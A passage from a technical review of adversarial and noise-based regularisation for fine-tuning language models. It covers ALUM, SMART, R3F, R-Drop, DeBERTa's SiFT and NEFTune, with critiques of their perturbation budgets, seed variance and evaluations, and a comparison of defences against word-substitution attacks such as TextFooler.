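| SQuAD 2.0 (adds unanswerable questions) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| MNLI, new genres | 84.4 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| ANLI, test | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddOneSent | 64.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
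| HellaSwag, development | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

This is the best-controlled evidence in either paper. Longer training explains nearly half of the apparent gain on SQuAD 1.1 and about a third of it on SQuAD 2.0, but ALUM beats the longer run in every comparison. ALUM also beat the shorter ordinary run on three biomedical datasets that test finding the names of genes, diseases and similar terms. On the disease set, F1 rose from 84.6 to 86.9, although the pre-training text was Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues did not test the longer run on these datasets.

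Each model was pre-trained only once, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can perform differently on later tasks, so chance may account for some of the difference between the models. Chance is unlikely to explain all eight gains, but the gains are not independent because they come from the same pair of models.

### Continuing the training of RoBERTa

RoBERTa had already been trained on more than ten times as much text as BERT, and further ordinary training no longer helped it. When Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large for another 100,000 steps on 82 gigabytes of text, MNLI accuracy went from 90.2 to 90.3 percent and SST-2 from 96.4 to 96.3. The same extra training with the smoothness term brought them to 90.9 and 96.6 percent. Gains on the other GLUE tasks were mostly under a point, and STS-B fell from 92.4 to 92.1.

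On the harder sets, the continued model gained more:

| Test | RoBERTa-large | After ALUM continuation |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, development | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent, F1 | 72.3 | 75.5 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddOneSent, F1 | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| HellaSwag, test | 85.2 | 85.6 |

The F1 scores here appear under "exact match" in the paper. The paper must have swapped the two columns for RoBERTa, because every exact match gets full F1 credit, so a model's F1 score cannot be lower than its exact-match score. ALUM reached 57.0 percent on the ANLI test set, a gain of 7.3 or 3.3 points depending on which baseline is right. None of these four comparisons includes RoBERTa with continued pre-training but no perturbations, so that control covers only MNLI and SST-2.

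ALUM reached 57.0 percent on ANLI with adversarial training only in pre-training, and SMART reached 57.1 percent with it only in fine-tuning. Using both raised accuracy by only 1.1 points over ALUM alone on the ANLI development set, and from 93.0 to 93.4 percent on the test set of SNLI, an older inference dataset. Adversarial training evidently gives much the same benefit at either stage, but it takes far less computation in fine-tuning. Continuing RoBERTa's pre-training with ALUM took a week on 32 graphics processors, though the resulting model can be used for any number of later tasks without more adversarial training.

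Later work on adversarial pre-training changed the target of the attack. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) chooses perturbations that most alter the model's vectors for words in context, then discards the part of the model that turned those vectors into word predictions. It reports further gains on HellaSwag, ANLI and AdvGLUE, a version of GLUE made of adversarial examples.

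### Whether accuracy and robustness rose together

Accuracy and robustness scores both rose, and Liu and colleagues present this as progress on the conflict between the two that image researchers had found. They suggest that pre-training may help because it uses unlabelled data, which had also eased the conflict on images, and that perturbing embeddings may keep the altered inputs closer to realistic ones than perturbing pixels does. They leave both ideas for later study.

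The image results concern a different quantity, because image researchers attacked each model separately, whereas ANLI and HellaSwag contain the same examples for every model in the comparison. AddSent comes closest to a real attack, but it only picks the most damaging of several candidate sentences. Neither paper measures how much the loss can rise within a perturbation budget around each text, as Zhu and colleagues did for FreeLB, or attacks its models with word substitutions.

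ALUM's gains on hard examples may come from its being a better model in general, and the BERT table allows a rough test of that explanation. Measuring error as the shortfall from 100, ALUM had 5 to 12 percent less error than the 1.6-million-step control on SQuAD and MNLI, and 4 to 12 percent less on ANLI, Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag. The gains in points look larger on the harder sets because there was more error to remove. The proportional gains were about the same on ordinary and hard text, as one would expect if ALUM improved generalisation without adding special resistance to attack.

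Varying α would directly test whether accuracy and robustness conflict. Liu and colleagues say that α balances ordinary errors against robust ones, but they report only one value for each stage of training, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried seven for TRADES. At the values Liu and colleagues used, both scores may still be rising, as they are for image classifiers when the training set is small, and the conflict could appear at larger values. The results are therefore good evidence that this much regularisation helps language models, but they do not show whether accuracy and worst-case robustness conflict in text.

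### A budget of 10⁻⁵

The printed settings raise a more basic doubt, about whether the perturbations are large enough to matter. A text of 128 tokens with 768 coordinates each has 98,304 coordinates. If every one moves by the full 10⁻⁵, the squared L2 size of the perturbation is

98,304 × (10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁵

and its length is about 0.003. FreeLB's budgets for a whole text run from 0.15 to 0.6, so even the smallest is nearly 50 times as long and, squared, more than 2,000 times as large. In the very small BERT for which exact distances between tokens are known, the closest pair is 0.030 apart in the L∞ norm, 3,000 times this budget.

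The second-order formula gives a largest one-way divergence of ½‖δ‖²λ₁, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶ times λ₁, and the symmetrised divergence is twice that. With α = 1, λ₁ would have to be about 1,000 for the smoothness term to add even 0.01 to the loss. For a two-class model that is completely undecided, a λ₁ of 1,000 means that shifting the embeddings of the whole text by a total length of 0.016 can change the score by 1. A few fragile examples may be that sensitive. If the model is 99 percent sure of an example, the same sensitivity of the score gives a λ₁ of only 40, because p(1 − p) is 25 times smaller. The term should therefore be negligible for most examples, and raising α to 5 or 10 does not come close to making up a factor of 2,000.

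Whether the perturbation is adversarial then depends on how the method handles the gradient. SMART's normalised step has a largest coordinate of 10⁻³, a hundred times the limit ε. Most coordinates should therefore reach the limit, which makes the perturbation close to ε times the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM. It is tiny but points in a damaging direction.

ALUM's printed step uses the gradient without rescaling it, and the gradient is tiny near δ = 0. To second order it equals Hδ, so the step turns δ into δ + ηHδ. Before any clipping, the part of the noise along the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of 1 + ηλ₁. With η = 10⁻³, λ₁ would have to be 1,000 for the step to double that part. In the logistic example, where λ₁ is 4.9, the step increases that part by half a percent. Unless the model is extremely sensitive, the printed algorithm trains on almost pure random noise with a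 standard deviation of 10⁻⁵.

Suppose λ₁ is 1,000 and no other direction matters. Random noise of that size then produces an average divergence of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The attack step raises it to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying by α = 10 gives a penalty of 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is about half a million times smaller than the loss for the masked word in the film example, which is 0.92. A penalty this small is very unlikely to have raised F1 on Adversarial SQuAD by four points, so the method used in the experiments probably differed from the one printed in the paper.

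### What the released code appears to do

Both groups fine-tuned with mt-dnn, Microsoft's public software for these methods. Users who have read its perturbation code say it follows a different order of operations from the SMART paper. The code multiplies the raw gradient by the step size, adds the initial noise, and then divides the sum by its largest absolute coordinate. One user found that the gradient part was around 10⁻¹³ when the noise was around 10⁻⁵.

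Schneider (2022), an independent reimplementation in *smart_pytorch*, follows that order. The default step size is 10⁻³ and the noise is 10⁻⁵, as in the papers. The code divides the perturbation by its largest coordinate, so the new largest coordinate is close to 1, whatever the original size. It has a setting called epsilon, 10⁻⁶, but only adds it to the divisor to prevent division by zero. The code never clips the perturbation to a small budget.

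The logistic classifier with weights (3, 4) shows how far apart the three versions are. Start at the input (0.2, 0.1) with δ = (10⁻⁵, 0), for which the gradient of the KL divergence is (1.8 × 10⁻⁵, 2.4 × 10⁻⁵):

| Version | Final δ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| ALUM as printed | (10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁸) | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| SMART as printed | (10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *smart_pytorch* | (0.91, 0.002) | 0.45 |

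In the first and last rows, δ keeps almost exactly the direction of its random start. Only SMART as printed turns δ towards the worst corner of the budget. The version in the last row produces a divergence nearly a billion times larger than SMART's, almost entirely because its perturbation is larger.

The same happens with real embeddings. *smart_pytorch* rescales each token separately. Among 768 normally distributed numbers, the largest is usually about 3.4 times the standard deviation. Dividing by the largest therefore leaves a typical coordinate at about 0.3 and the largest close to 1, which is 100,000 times the budget in the papers. If mt-dnn works as its users describe, SMART and the fine-tuning half of the combined experiments probably penalised changes in prediction under large, almost random noise.

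That conclusion is an inference from later code and users' reports. The published software may differ from what ran in 2019, and Liu and colleagues pre-trained their models with other programs built on Megatron and fairseq. The *mt-dnn* project keeps the ALUM code in a separate folder. It no longer hosts trained models publicly, so the originals can't simply be downloaded to measure their smoothness.

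Dropout is another possible explanation, even if the papers describe the perturbation correctly. Zhu and colleagues used the same dropout mask for every pass over a batch, but neither SMART nor ALUM mentions doing so. If the clean and perturbed passes use different masks, their predictions differ even when δ is zero, and the "smoothness" term penalises disagreement between two random versions of the same network. The Π-Model, which penalises a similar disagreement, reduced error on images. With a perturbation of 10⁻⁵, the masks would have a far larger effect than δ.

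Rounding can remove a perturbation as small as 10⁻⁵. The software described in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* has an option for 16-bit arithmetic. In that format, numbers near 0.05 are about 3 × 10⁻⁵ apart, so adding 10⁻⁵ to an embedding coordinate of that size leaves it unchanged.

An attempt to reuse the printed settings elsewhere found little benefit. Grosso, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models*, adapted two translation models to medical text from English to French, with and without SMART's smoothness term. They hoped it would also stop the models from forgetting other languages. These are their BLEU scores:

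| Model | Text | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | Medical | 26.94 | 36.05 | 35.93 |
| M2M100 | General, English to French | 28.63 | 26.90 | 26.41 |
| mBART50 | Medical | 23.99 | 33.87 | 30.30 |
| mBART50 | General, English to French | 31.25 | 27.10 | 26.10 |

SMART did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with M2M100 and clearly worse with mBART50. But Grosso and colleagues found that the scores depended less on the learning rate with SMART, and they recommend it to people who lack the resources for a long search for good settings. Their printed algorithm has no projection step, so the size of the perturbation is unclear here too.

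SMART and ALUM measured gains on BERT and RoBERTa. Testing whether the adversarial step contributed to those gains would require repeating the training without it while keeping the noise, the penalty and the dropout masks the same.

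## Whether random noise does as well, 2020 onwards

SMART's ablation did not show whether the adversarial perturbation or the penalty on changed predictions had helped. The same uncertainty applies to most of the gains in clean accuracy on text. The gains may depend on finding the worst perturbation within the budget, or they may come only from making predictions consistent under some perturbation, in which case the search for δ is unnecessary. In experiments by Miyato and colleagues, random noise had produced about two fifths to three fifths of the improvement from virtual adversarial training. From 2020, several groups dropped the search.

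### R3F: SMART without the search

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced SMART's worst perturbation with a random draw z. Their method, R3F, solves

min over θ of E[ ℓ(θ, x, y) + α S( p(·|x, θ), p(·|x + z, θ) ) ]

S is the symmetrised KL divergence that SMART uses. Each coordinate of z comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or from a uniform distribution between −σ and σ. A variant called R4F also divides each weight matrix in the output layers by its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch a vector. This prevents the output layers from amplifying a small change in the model's internal representation of the text.

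Aghajanyan and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for R3F. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, R3F needs a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. They estimate that SMART and FreeLB need at least twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Their count probably understates R3F's computation. If gradients flow through both the clean and the noisy pass, R3F needs about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and SMART, counted the same way, needs about three times as much.

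"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" (2020) gave each method it ran the same tuning budget, then repeated the best settings with ten random seeds. On the three tasks for which it plots every run, R3F had a higher median and a higher maximum than SMART. The paper also fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. R3F or R4F, which both use random noise, did best on all six, so noise preserved more of the general knowledge from pre-training than SMART did. Because R3F needs less computation than SMART, the paper could also test it on text generation. On Gigaword, a set of news headlines, R3F raised the word overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-1) from 39.29 to 40.45.

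This result does not clearly show that noise works better than the adversarial direction, for two reasons. First, if the released SMART software works as its users describe, it penalises changes in predictions under large, almost random noise, so the experiment compares two kinds of noise. Second, R3F's noise is tiny. Aghajanyan and colleagues set σ to 10⁻⁵ and kept dropout at 0.1, so unless the passes with and without noise used the same dropout mask, the difference in masks changed the predictions far more than the noise did.

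The logistic classifier with weights (3, 4) and input (0.2, 0.1) shows the difference between noise and dropout. Noise with σ = 10⁻⁵ produces an average S of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose instead that one pass keeps both features and the other drops the second, with the surviving features divided by 0.9 as dropout requires. The scores are then 1.11 and 0.67, and S is 0.041, about 80 million times larger.

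### R-Drop: dropout as the only perturbation

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, removed the noise and kept the dropout. They run each example through the model twice with independent masks, which gives two predictions p₁ and p₂, and minimise

−log p₁(y) − log p₂(y) + (α/2) S(p₁, p₂)

Each update takes about as much computation as one with a doubled batch. Liang and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce a mismatch between training and testing, not as smoothing around the input. Dropout trains many partial networks, but the full network makes the predictions at test time. Liang and colleagues prove for a linear model that keeping the partial networks in agreement limits the gap between their average loss and the full network's loss.

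R-Drop raised RoBERTa-large's average over eight GLUE development sets from 88.93 to 89.73 and BERT-base's from 82.85 to 84.06. It also worked well on translation, where a standard transformer's average over eight small datasets rose from 32.44 to 34.68 BLEU. These are the GLUE development scores for RoBERTa-large with each method:

| Training | What changes between passes | MNLI | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
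|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 90.2 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| FreeLB | Adversarial δ | 90.6 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| SMART | Adversarial δ, as published | 91.1 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| R3F | Random noise | 91.1 | 88.5 | 71.2 | 97.0 |
| R-Drop | Dropout mask | 90.9 | 88.4 | 70.0 | 96.9 |

The four methods score within about a point of each other, except for SMART's score on RTE, which did not hold up on the test set. The groups also reported their results differently (FreeLB's figures are medians of five runs and R3F's are the best of ten), so the table can't be used to rank the methods, but it does show that a method without any attack can get most of the gain.

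*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) left SMART and FreeLB out of its experiments on the grounds that R3F had already outperformed both, but the figures above are too close to support that claim.

### DeBERTa and the case for the adversarial direction

The best results for an adversarial method in this period came from *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which fine-tuned a much larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using a form of virtual adversarial training called scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT). Embeddings differ in length from word to word and from model to model, so a perturbation of fixed length changes some proportionally more than others. These differences in length grow with model size, and He and colleagues found that they made adversarial training unstable in large models. SiFT therefore normalises the embeddings before perturbing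 them. Miyato and colleagues had also normalised embeddings, but to stop the model from reducing the perturbation's effect by making the embeddings larger.

SiFT improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model on all eight GLUE tasks and raised its average from 91.17 to 91.93. RTE rose from 93.9 to 96.5, CoLA from 72.0 to 73.5 and MNLI from 91.7 to 92.0. With SiFT, the model also became the first single model to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE, scoring 89.9 against 89.8, though He and colleagues give no SuperGLUE score for the model without SiFT.

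An improvement on all eight tasks is unlikely to be luck. But the comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning, and R-Drop improved RoBERTa-large by about as much, 0.80 points against 0.76 for SiFT. He and colleagues did not try random noise on the normalised embeddings, which would separate the effect of the perturbation's direction from that of the penalty. They report that normalisation substantially improved the fine-tuned models, but give no figures for SiFT with and without it.

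A small recent comparison comes from a competition in 2026. The *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* system judged whether syllogisms were valid regardless of whether their conclusions were plausible. ("All birds can swim; eagles are birds; eagles can swim" is valid.) In one subtask, the text also contained irrelevant premises. The ranking score divides accuracy by a penalty that grows when plausibility affects the answers. On the base-size model, the team tried these additions to a loss that already included two terms against that bias:

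| Added to the loss | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between wordings | 97.89 | 45.03 |
| Squared difference between wordings, and FreeLB | 99.47 | 57.53 |
| KL divergence between wordings | 99.47 | 57.53 |

The last two tied exactly, so the team kept the KL term, which needed fewer passes, and reached a perfect score with it on a larger model. The KL term penalises different predictions for a simple syllogism and a reworded version of it, such as "All A are B" and "If something is A, then it is B". It involves no noise, so the tie suggests that real paraphrases can replace adversarial perturbations when a program can generate them.

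This is weak evidence, however. The percentages imply 190 test items, so the two tied systems each made one error and the system without FreeLB made four. The ranking score exaggerates such differences, since one error lowers it from 100 to below 60.

### How much of a gain is luck

Many of the gains claimed on small GLUE tasks are no larger than the differences between runs. The development sets are small, with 276 examples for RTE and 408 for MRPC, so an RTE accuracy of 88 percent has a standard error of about two points even for a single fixed model. Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed, which sets the initial output layer and the order of the data.

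Reporting only the best of several runs makes random variation between seeds look like a gain. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on RTE had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That is 2.6 points, close to FreeLB's median gain of 2.5 points on the same task.

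Aghajanyan and colleagues published both the median and the best of ten runs, which makes the effect visible. Their "improved recipe" is ordinary fine-tuning with longer training and a standard correction to the optimiser:

| Training | MRPC median | MRPC best | CoLA median | CoLA best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 89.1 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Improved recipe | 89.1 | 91.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
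| R3F | 91.2 | 91.6 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| R4F | 90.1 | 90.9 | 70.1 | 70.6 |

On MRPC, the improved recipe raised the median by 4.7 points without any regulariser, and R3F added another 2.1. A comparison of R3F with ordinary fine-tuning alone would have attributed all 6.8 points to R3F. Among the best runs, R3F's lead over the improved recipe shrinks to half a point, or two sentence pairs. R3F keeps more of its gain on CoLA. On SST-2, its median was 96.2, below the improved recipe's 96.9 by six sentences.

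R3F's best and median runs on MRPC differ by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. A regulariser may therefore help on small tasks largely by preventing bad runs. This would explain why SMART achieved nearly all of its gain on RTE with either of its two penalties alone.

MNLI gives a fairer test because it has nearly 10,000 development examples and scores vary little between seeds. When He and colleagues fine-tuned two base-size models on it five times each, each model's scores varied by no more than 0.4 points. On RoBERTa-large, SMART and R3F each raised the MNLI score by 0.9 points, R-Drop by 0.7 and FreeLB by 0.4. Regularisation probably helps on MNLI, but there is no sign in these results that the adversarial direction adds anything.

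### NEFTune: noise in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into one that follows requests, by fine-tuning it on pairs of instructions and good responses. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings during this stage. For a text of L tokens with d coordinates each, they draw every coordinate of the noise uniformly from the range

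−ε/√(Ld) to ε/√(Ld)

The paper uses α for ε. The noise typically has a total length of ε/√3, regardless of how long the text is. Training then minimises the ordinary next-token loss at the noisy embeddings, without a smoothness term or a second pass.

This noise is FreeLB's random start without the attack and with a much larger ε. Jain and colleagues took the scaling rule from FreeLB but set ε to 5, 10 or 15, where Zhu and colleagues had used 0.15 to 0.6. Even so, in the 5,200 training texts they checked, the closest word to every noisy embedding was still the original one at all three levels.

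They measured the results with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. These are the percentages of comparisons won by LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, after tuning on four datasets:

| Training | Alpaca | Evol-Instruct | ShareGPT | OpenPlatypus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.79 | 70.34 | 68.74 | 62.00 |
| With NEFTune | 64.69 | 79.60 | 76.28 | 70.61 |

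Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. With ChatGPT as the judge, the gain on Alpaca was 14 points instead of 35. Jain and colleagues also picked the noise level for each dataset by its AlpacaEval score, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" compared random noise with adversarial perturbations directly. LLaMA-1-7B, tuned on Evol-Instruct and judged by ChatGPT, scored 62.30 with ordinary training, 63.48 with FreeLB after a hyperparameter search, and 67.45 with NEFTune. The paper does not give the range of that search, so it may not have included perturbations as large as NEFTune's. In another test, NEFTune with frozen embeddings scored 61.06 on Alpaca, compared with 62.55 when the embeddings could change and 48.26 without noise, so rescaling of the embeddings does not explain the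 gain.

### The objection about longer answers

NEFTune made answers much longer, and judges tend to prefer long answers. After tuning on Alpaca, the average answer grew from 375 to 1,062 characters. Jain and colleagues tried to produce the same improvement by lengthening the answers of an ordinary model, here LLaMA-1-7B:

| Setting | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.36 | 375 |
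| Prevented from stopping before 250 tokens | 38.58 | 1,111 |
| Asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.01 | 621 |
| NEFTune | 61.99 | 1,058 |

The researchers concluded that length alone cannot explain the gain. The experiment does rule out padding, but no control produced answers that were both as long as NEFTune's and naturally written. One added instruction also recovered more than half of the gain, with answers little more than half as long as NEFTune's. The researchers then compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which was which. They preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 pairs and called 22 a draw, but they too may have favoured the longer answer.

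AlpacaEval added a correction for response length after Jain and colleagues published. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it as a statistical model that predicts each preference from the instruction, the language model and the difference in length, then estimates what the preference would have been with equal lengths.

Later tests found much smaller effects. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) tuned models on 1,000 long Alpaca examples with rewritten answers and scored them on AlpacaEval 2.0. NEFTune raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 6.00 to 7.88 percent, but gained at most 0.32 points on other base models and gave no consistent improvement on MT-Bench, another test of instruction following. *TACOS* (2025) reports a rise from 8.12 to 9.64 percent for Llama-2-7B with a different selection of 1,000 examples, a difference of about a dozen of the 805 instructions. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating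 Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), which adds noise to selected layers, found gains in many settings, but only when the layers and the amount of noise were carefully chosen. The original jump of 35 points therefore seems to have depended on one dataset of short answers, a model that overfitted it, and a judge biased towards longer answers.

Jain and colleagues also favour the explanation that NEFTune reduces overfitting, although they say they do not fully understand why it works. After tuning on Alpaca, the NEFTune model had a higher loss on the training data than the ordinary model but a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, and its answers to training prompts copied less of the reference wording. When they trained small added matrices for one epoch instead of the whole model for three, which makes overfitting less likely, the best gain on Alpaca fell from 14 points to 5.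 In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) address overfitting without perturbations, by penalising the model for moving away from its pre-trained predictions. Their penalty resembles SMART's proximal penalty, but they flatten both sets of probabilities before comparing them. They report average relative gains of 8 to 20 percent on instruction tuning.

### Why weak noise can still improve accuracy

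In a high-dimensional space, random noise has only a small component in the most damaging direction. A text of 100 tokens in LLaMA-2-7B has 409,600 embedding coordinates. NEFTune noise with ε = 5 has a length of about 2.9, but its typical component along any one direction is 2.9/√409,600, or 0.0045. A single FreeLB attack step on RTE moves 0.03 in the damaging direction, nearly seven times as far. Training on such noise should therefore do very little against an attacker, and the experiments with noise-trained image networks confirmed this.

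Accuracy on new text depends on something else. An attacker looks for the one direction in which the loss rises most, whereas an ordinary new sentence differs from the training sentences in many directions that nobody chose to cause harm. What matters for it is closer to the model's average sensitivity, and noise acts on the average. The slope of the loss cancels out, because noise is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and the curvature remains. To second order, NEFTune's noise raises the expected loss by

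(ε²/6N) × (the sum of the loss's second derivatives over all N coordinates)

Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 10,000 others. Those 10,000 directions account for 99 percent of the total curvature. Training could flatten all of them and leave the first direction unchanged. This would remove nearly all of the average effect of random noise, but the model would be just as easy to attack.

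The number of sensitive directions also depends on the task. A two-class model has only one, to this order of approximation, so noise on its embeddings has little effect on its output. A chat model predicts every token of its answer from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so it may be sensitive in very many directions, and many small effects can add up. This may partly explain why noise in the embeddings had a visible effect in instruction tuning, while R3F's gains on classification probably come more from dropout.

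Experiments on hidden layers are consistent with these findings. *HyPe* (2022) added random noise to the internal representations of language models during fine-tuning and improved generalisation. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) used adversarial perturbations instead. Perturbing the middle layers sharply reduced accuracy, and perturbing only the embeddings gave the best results. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to internal states that no real sentence could produce. Random noise is less likely to produce such states because most of it points in harmless directions.

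*HyPe* also reports better scores on AdvGLUE, but AdvGLUE, like ANLI, is a fixed collection of texts, so the higher scores may only reflect better generalisation and don't necessarily contradict the theory that noise gives little robustness. Adversarial perturbations of embeddings may help in much the same way. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of adversarial training. Perturbing the embeddings clearly improved generalisation, but altering the input text during training, or adding altered examples to the training data beforehand, gave better robustness.

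## Whether embedding perturbations protect against changed words, 2020 onwards

Attackers enter text and can't perturb its embeddings directly, so training on perturbed embeddings helps against real attacks only if the resistance carries over to changed words. From 2020, several groups tested this by running word-substitution attacks against models trained in different ways. They found that training on perturbed embeddings gave partial protection.

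### Why a ball fits synonyms badly

The earlier toy example placed "good" at (0.8, 0.1) and "fine" at (0.7, 0.3). We can add "great" at (1.1, 0.2) and "bad" at (0.9, 0.0). A ball around "good" needs a radius of 0.32 to reach "great". It covers an area of 0.31 and includes "bad", which is only 0.14 from "good". The smallest upright rectangle around the three acceptable words, "good", "fine" and "great", has an area of 0.08, and their convex hull, a triangle, has an area of 0.035.

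The mismatch is far worse in a real model. A word and its eight substitutes span at most eight dimensions of a 768-dimensional BERT embedding, so nearly every direction in the ball leads away from all the substitutes.

The budgets in use are often too small for even one swap, and most attacks change several words. On AG News, a set of short news articles, Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed 22 percent of the words, or about nine per article. Neighbours in the very small BERT mentioned earlier are typically 0.106 apart in L∞ distance. At that distance, nine swaps need an L2 budget of at least 0.32 for the whole text, and probably several times more.

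### How the tests score a classifier

A word-substitution test runs an attack such as TextFooler separately on each test example. TextFooler has access only to the classifier's output probabilities. Papers report accuracy under attack and the attack success rate, which is the percentage of correctly classified examples that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. If accuracy falls from 90 to 18 percent, the success rate is 80 percent.

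Both figures depend on the attacker's limits, such as how many words it may change, how many substitutes it may try for each word, and how similar the new text must be to the original. Looser limits make every classifier look worse, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

### Whether the substitutes keep the meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that human readers often thought the altered texts had changed in meaning or looked suspicious. They built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler that uses the same search but bases its similarity limits on human judgement. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data lowered a model's accuracy, but adding TFAdjusted's did not.

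In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers short fragments with the changed word highlighted and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. Only 24 percent of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The three other attacks they tested did worse.

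Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every substitution was valid. If each substitution has a 24 percent chance of being valid, an attack that changes two words is valid 6 percent of the time, and one that changes three words is valid 1.4 percent of the time. Averaging over the number of words that each attack changes, they estimated that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning of the text.

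That estimate depends heavily on the threshold and on the assumption that substitutions are independent. The version of TextFooler that they tested also accepted words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues had reported a minimum of 0.7. Other evaluations were more favourable. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found TextFooler generally the best of the attacks it compared, and the only one to produce decent paraphrases of Yelp reviews. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to write such attacks under similar rules, and the results were no more natural or grammatical than the machine-generated ones. Some of the awkwardness may therefore come from having to change single words.

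The two sides also measured different things. A classifier that changes its answer is wrong if the correct label stays the same, even if the meaning shifts a little. By that standard, TextFooler does fairly well on film reviews, where Jin and colleagues found that the labels for original and altered texts agreed 92 percent of the time. It does worse where small distinctions matter. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people gave the original label to only 71.5 percent of altered question pairs. The label often changed because of swaps such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". Accuracy under attack therefore understates robustness by an amount that depends on the task, but researchers can still use it to compare classifiers that face the same attack.

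### Defences compared under equal conditions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They trained BERT with eleven defences and attacked each model under the same limits. An attacker could try up to 50 substitutes per word and change up to 30 percent of the words on AG News or 10 percent on IMDB, where texts are much longer. Defenders could not see the attacker's list of synonyms. One of the attacks, BERT-Attack, takes its substitutes from the words that BERT predicts for each position. Some of the accuracies are given below in percent, and those under attack were measured on 1,000 test examples.

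| Training | AG News, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
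| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

PGD and FreeLB, which perturb only the embeddings, made BERT more robust to every attack tested and slightly more accurate on clean text. On IMDB, FreeLB nearly tripled BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack. SAFER, which averages predictions over many randomly altered copies of a text, raised it even further.

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' version of FreeLB. It removes the projection that keeps δ within its budget and takes many more attack steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Each step has a fixed length η, so K steps can move the perturbation by at most Kη, and this limit replaces the budget. FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under TextFooler on both datasets, but on AG News it was slightly less accurate than plain FreeLB under BERT-Attack. Its 1.4-point lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack on IMDB is within the sampling error.

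In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the budget:

| Budget ε | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 95.4 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 95.5 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 94.9 | 45.8 |
| None | 95.2 | 45.2 | 94.9 | 45.8 |

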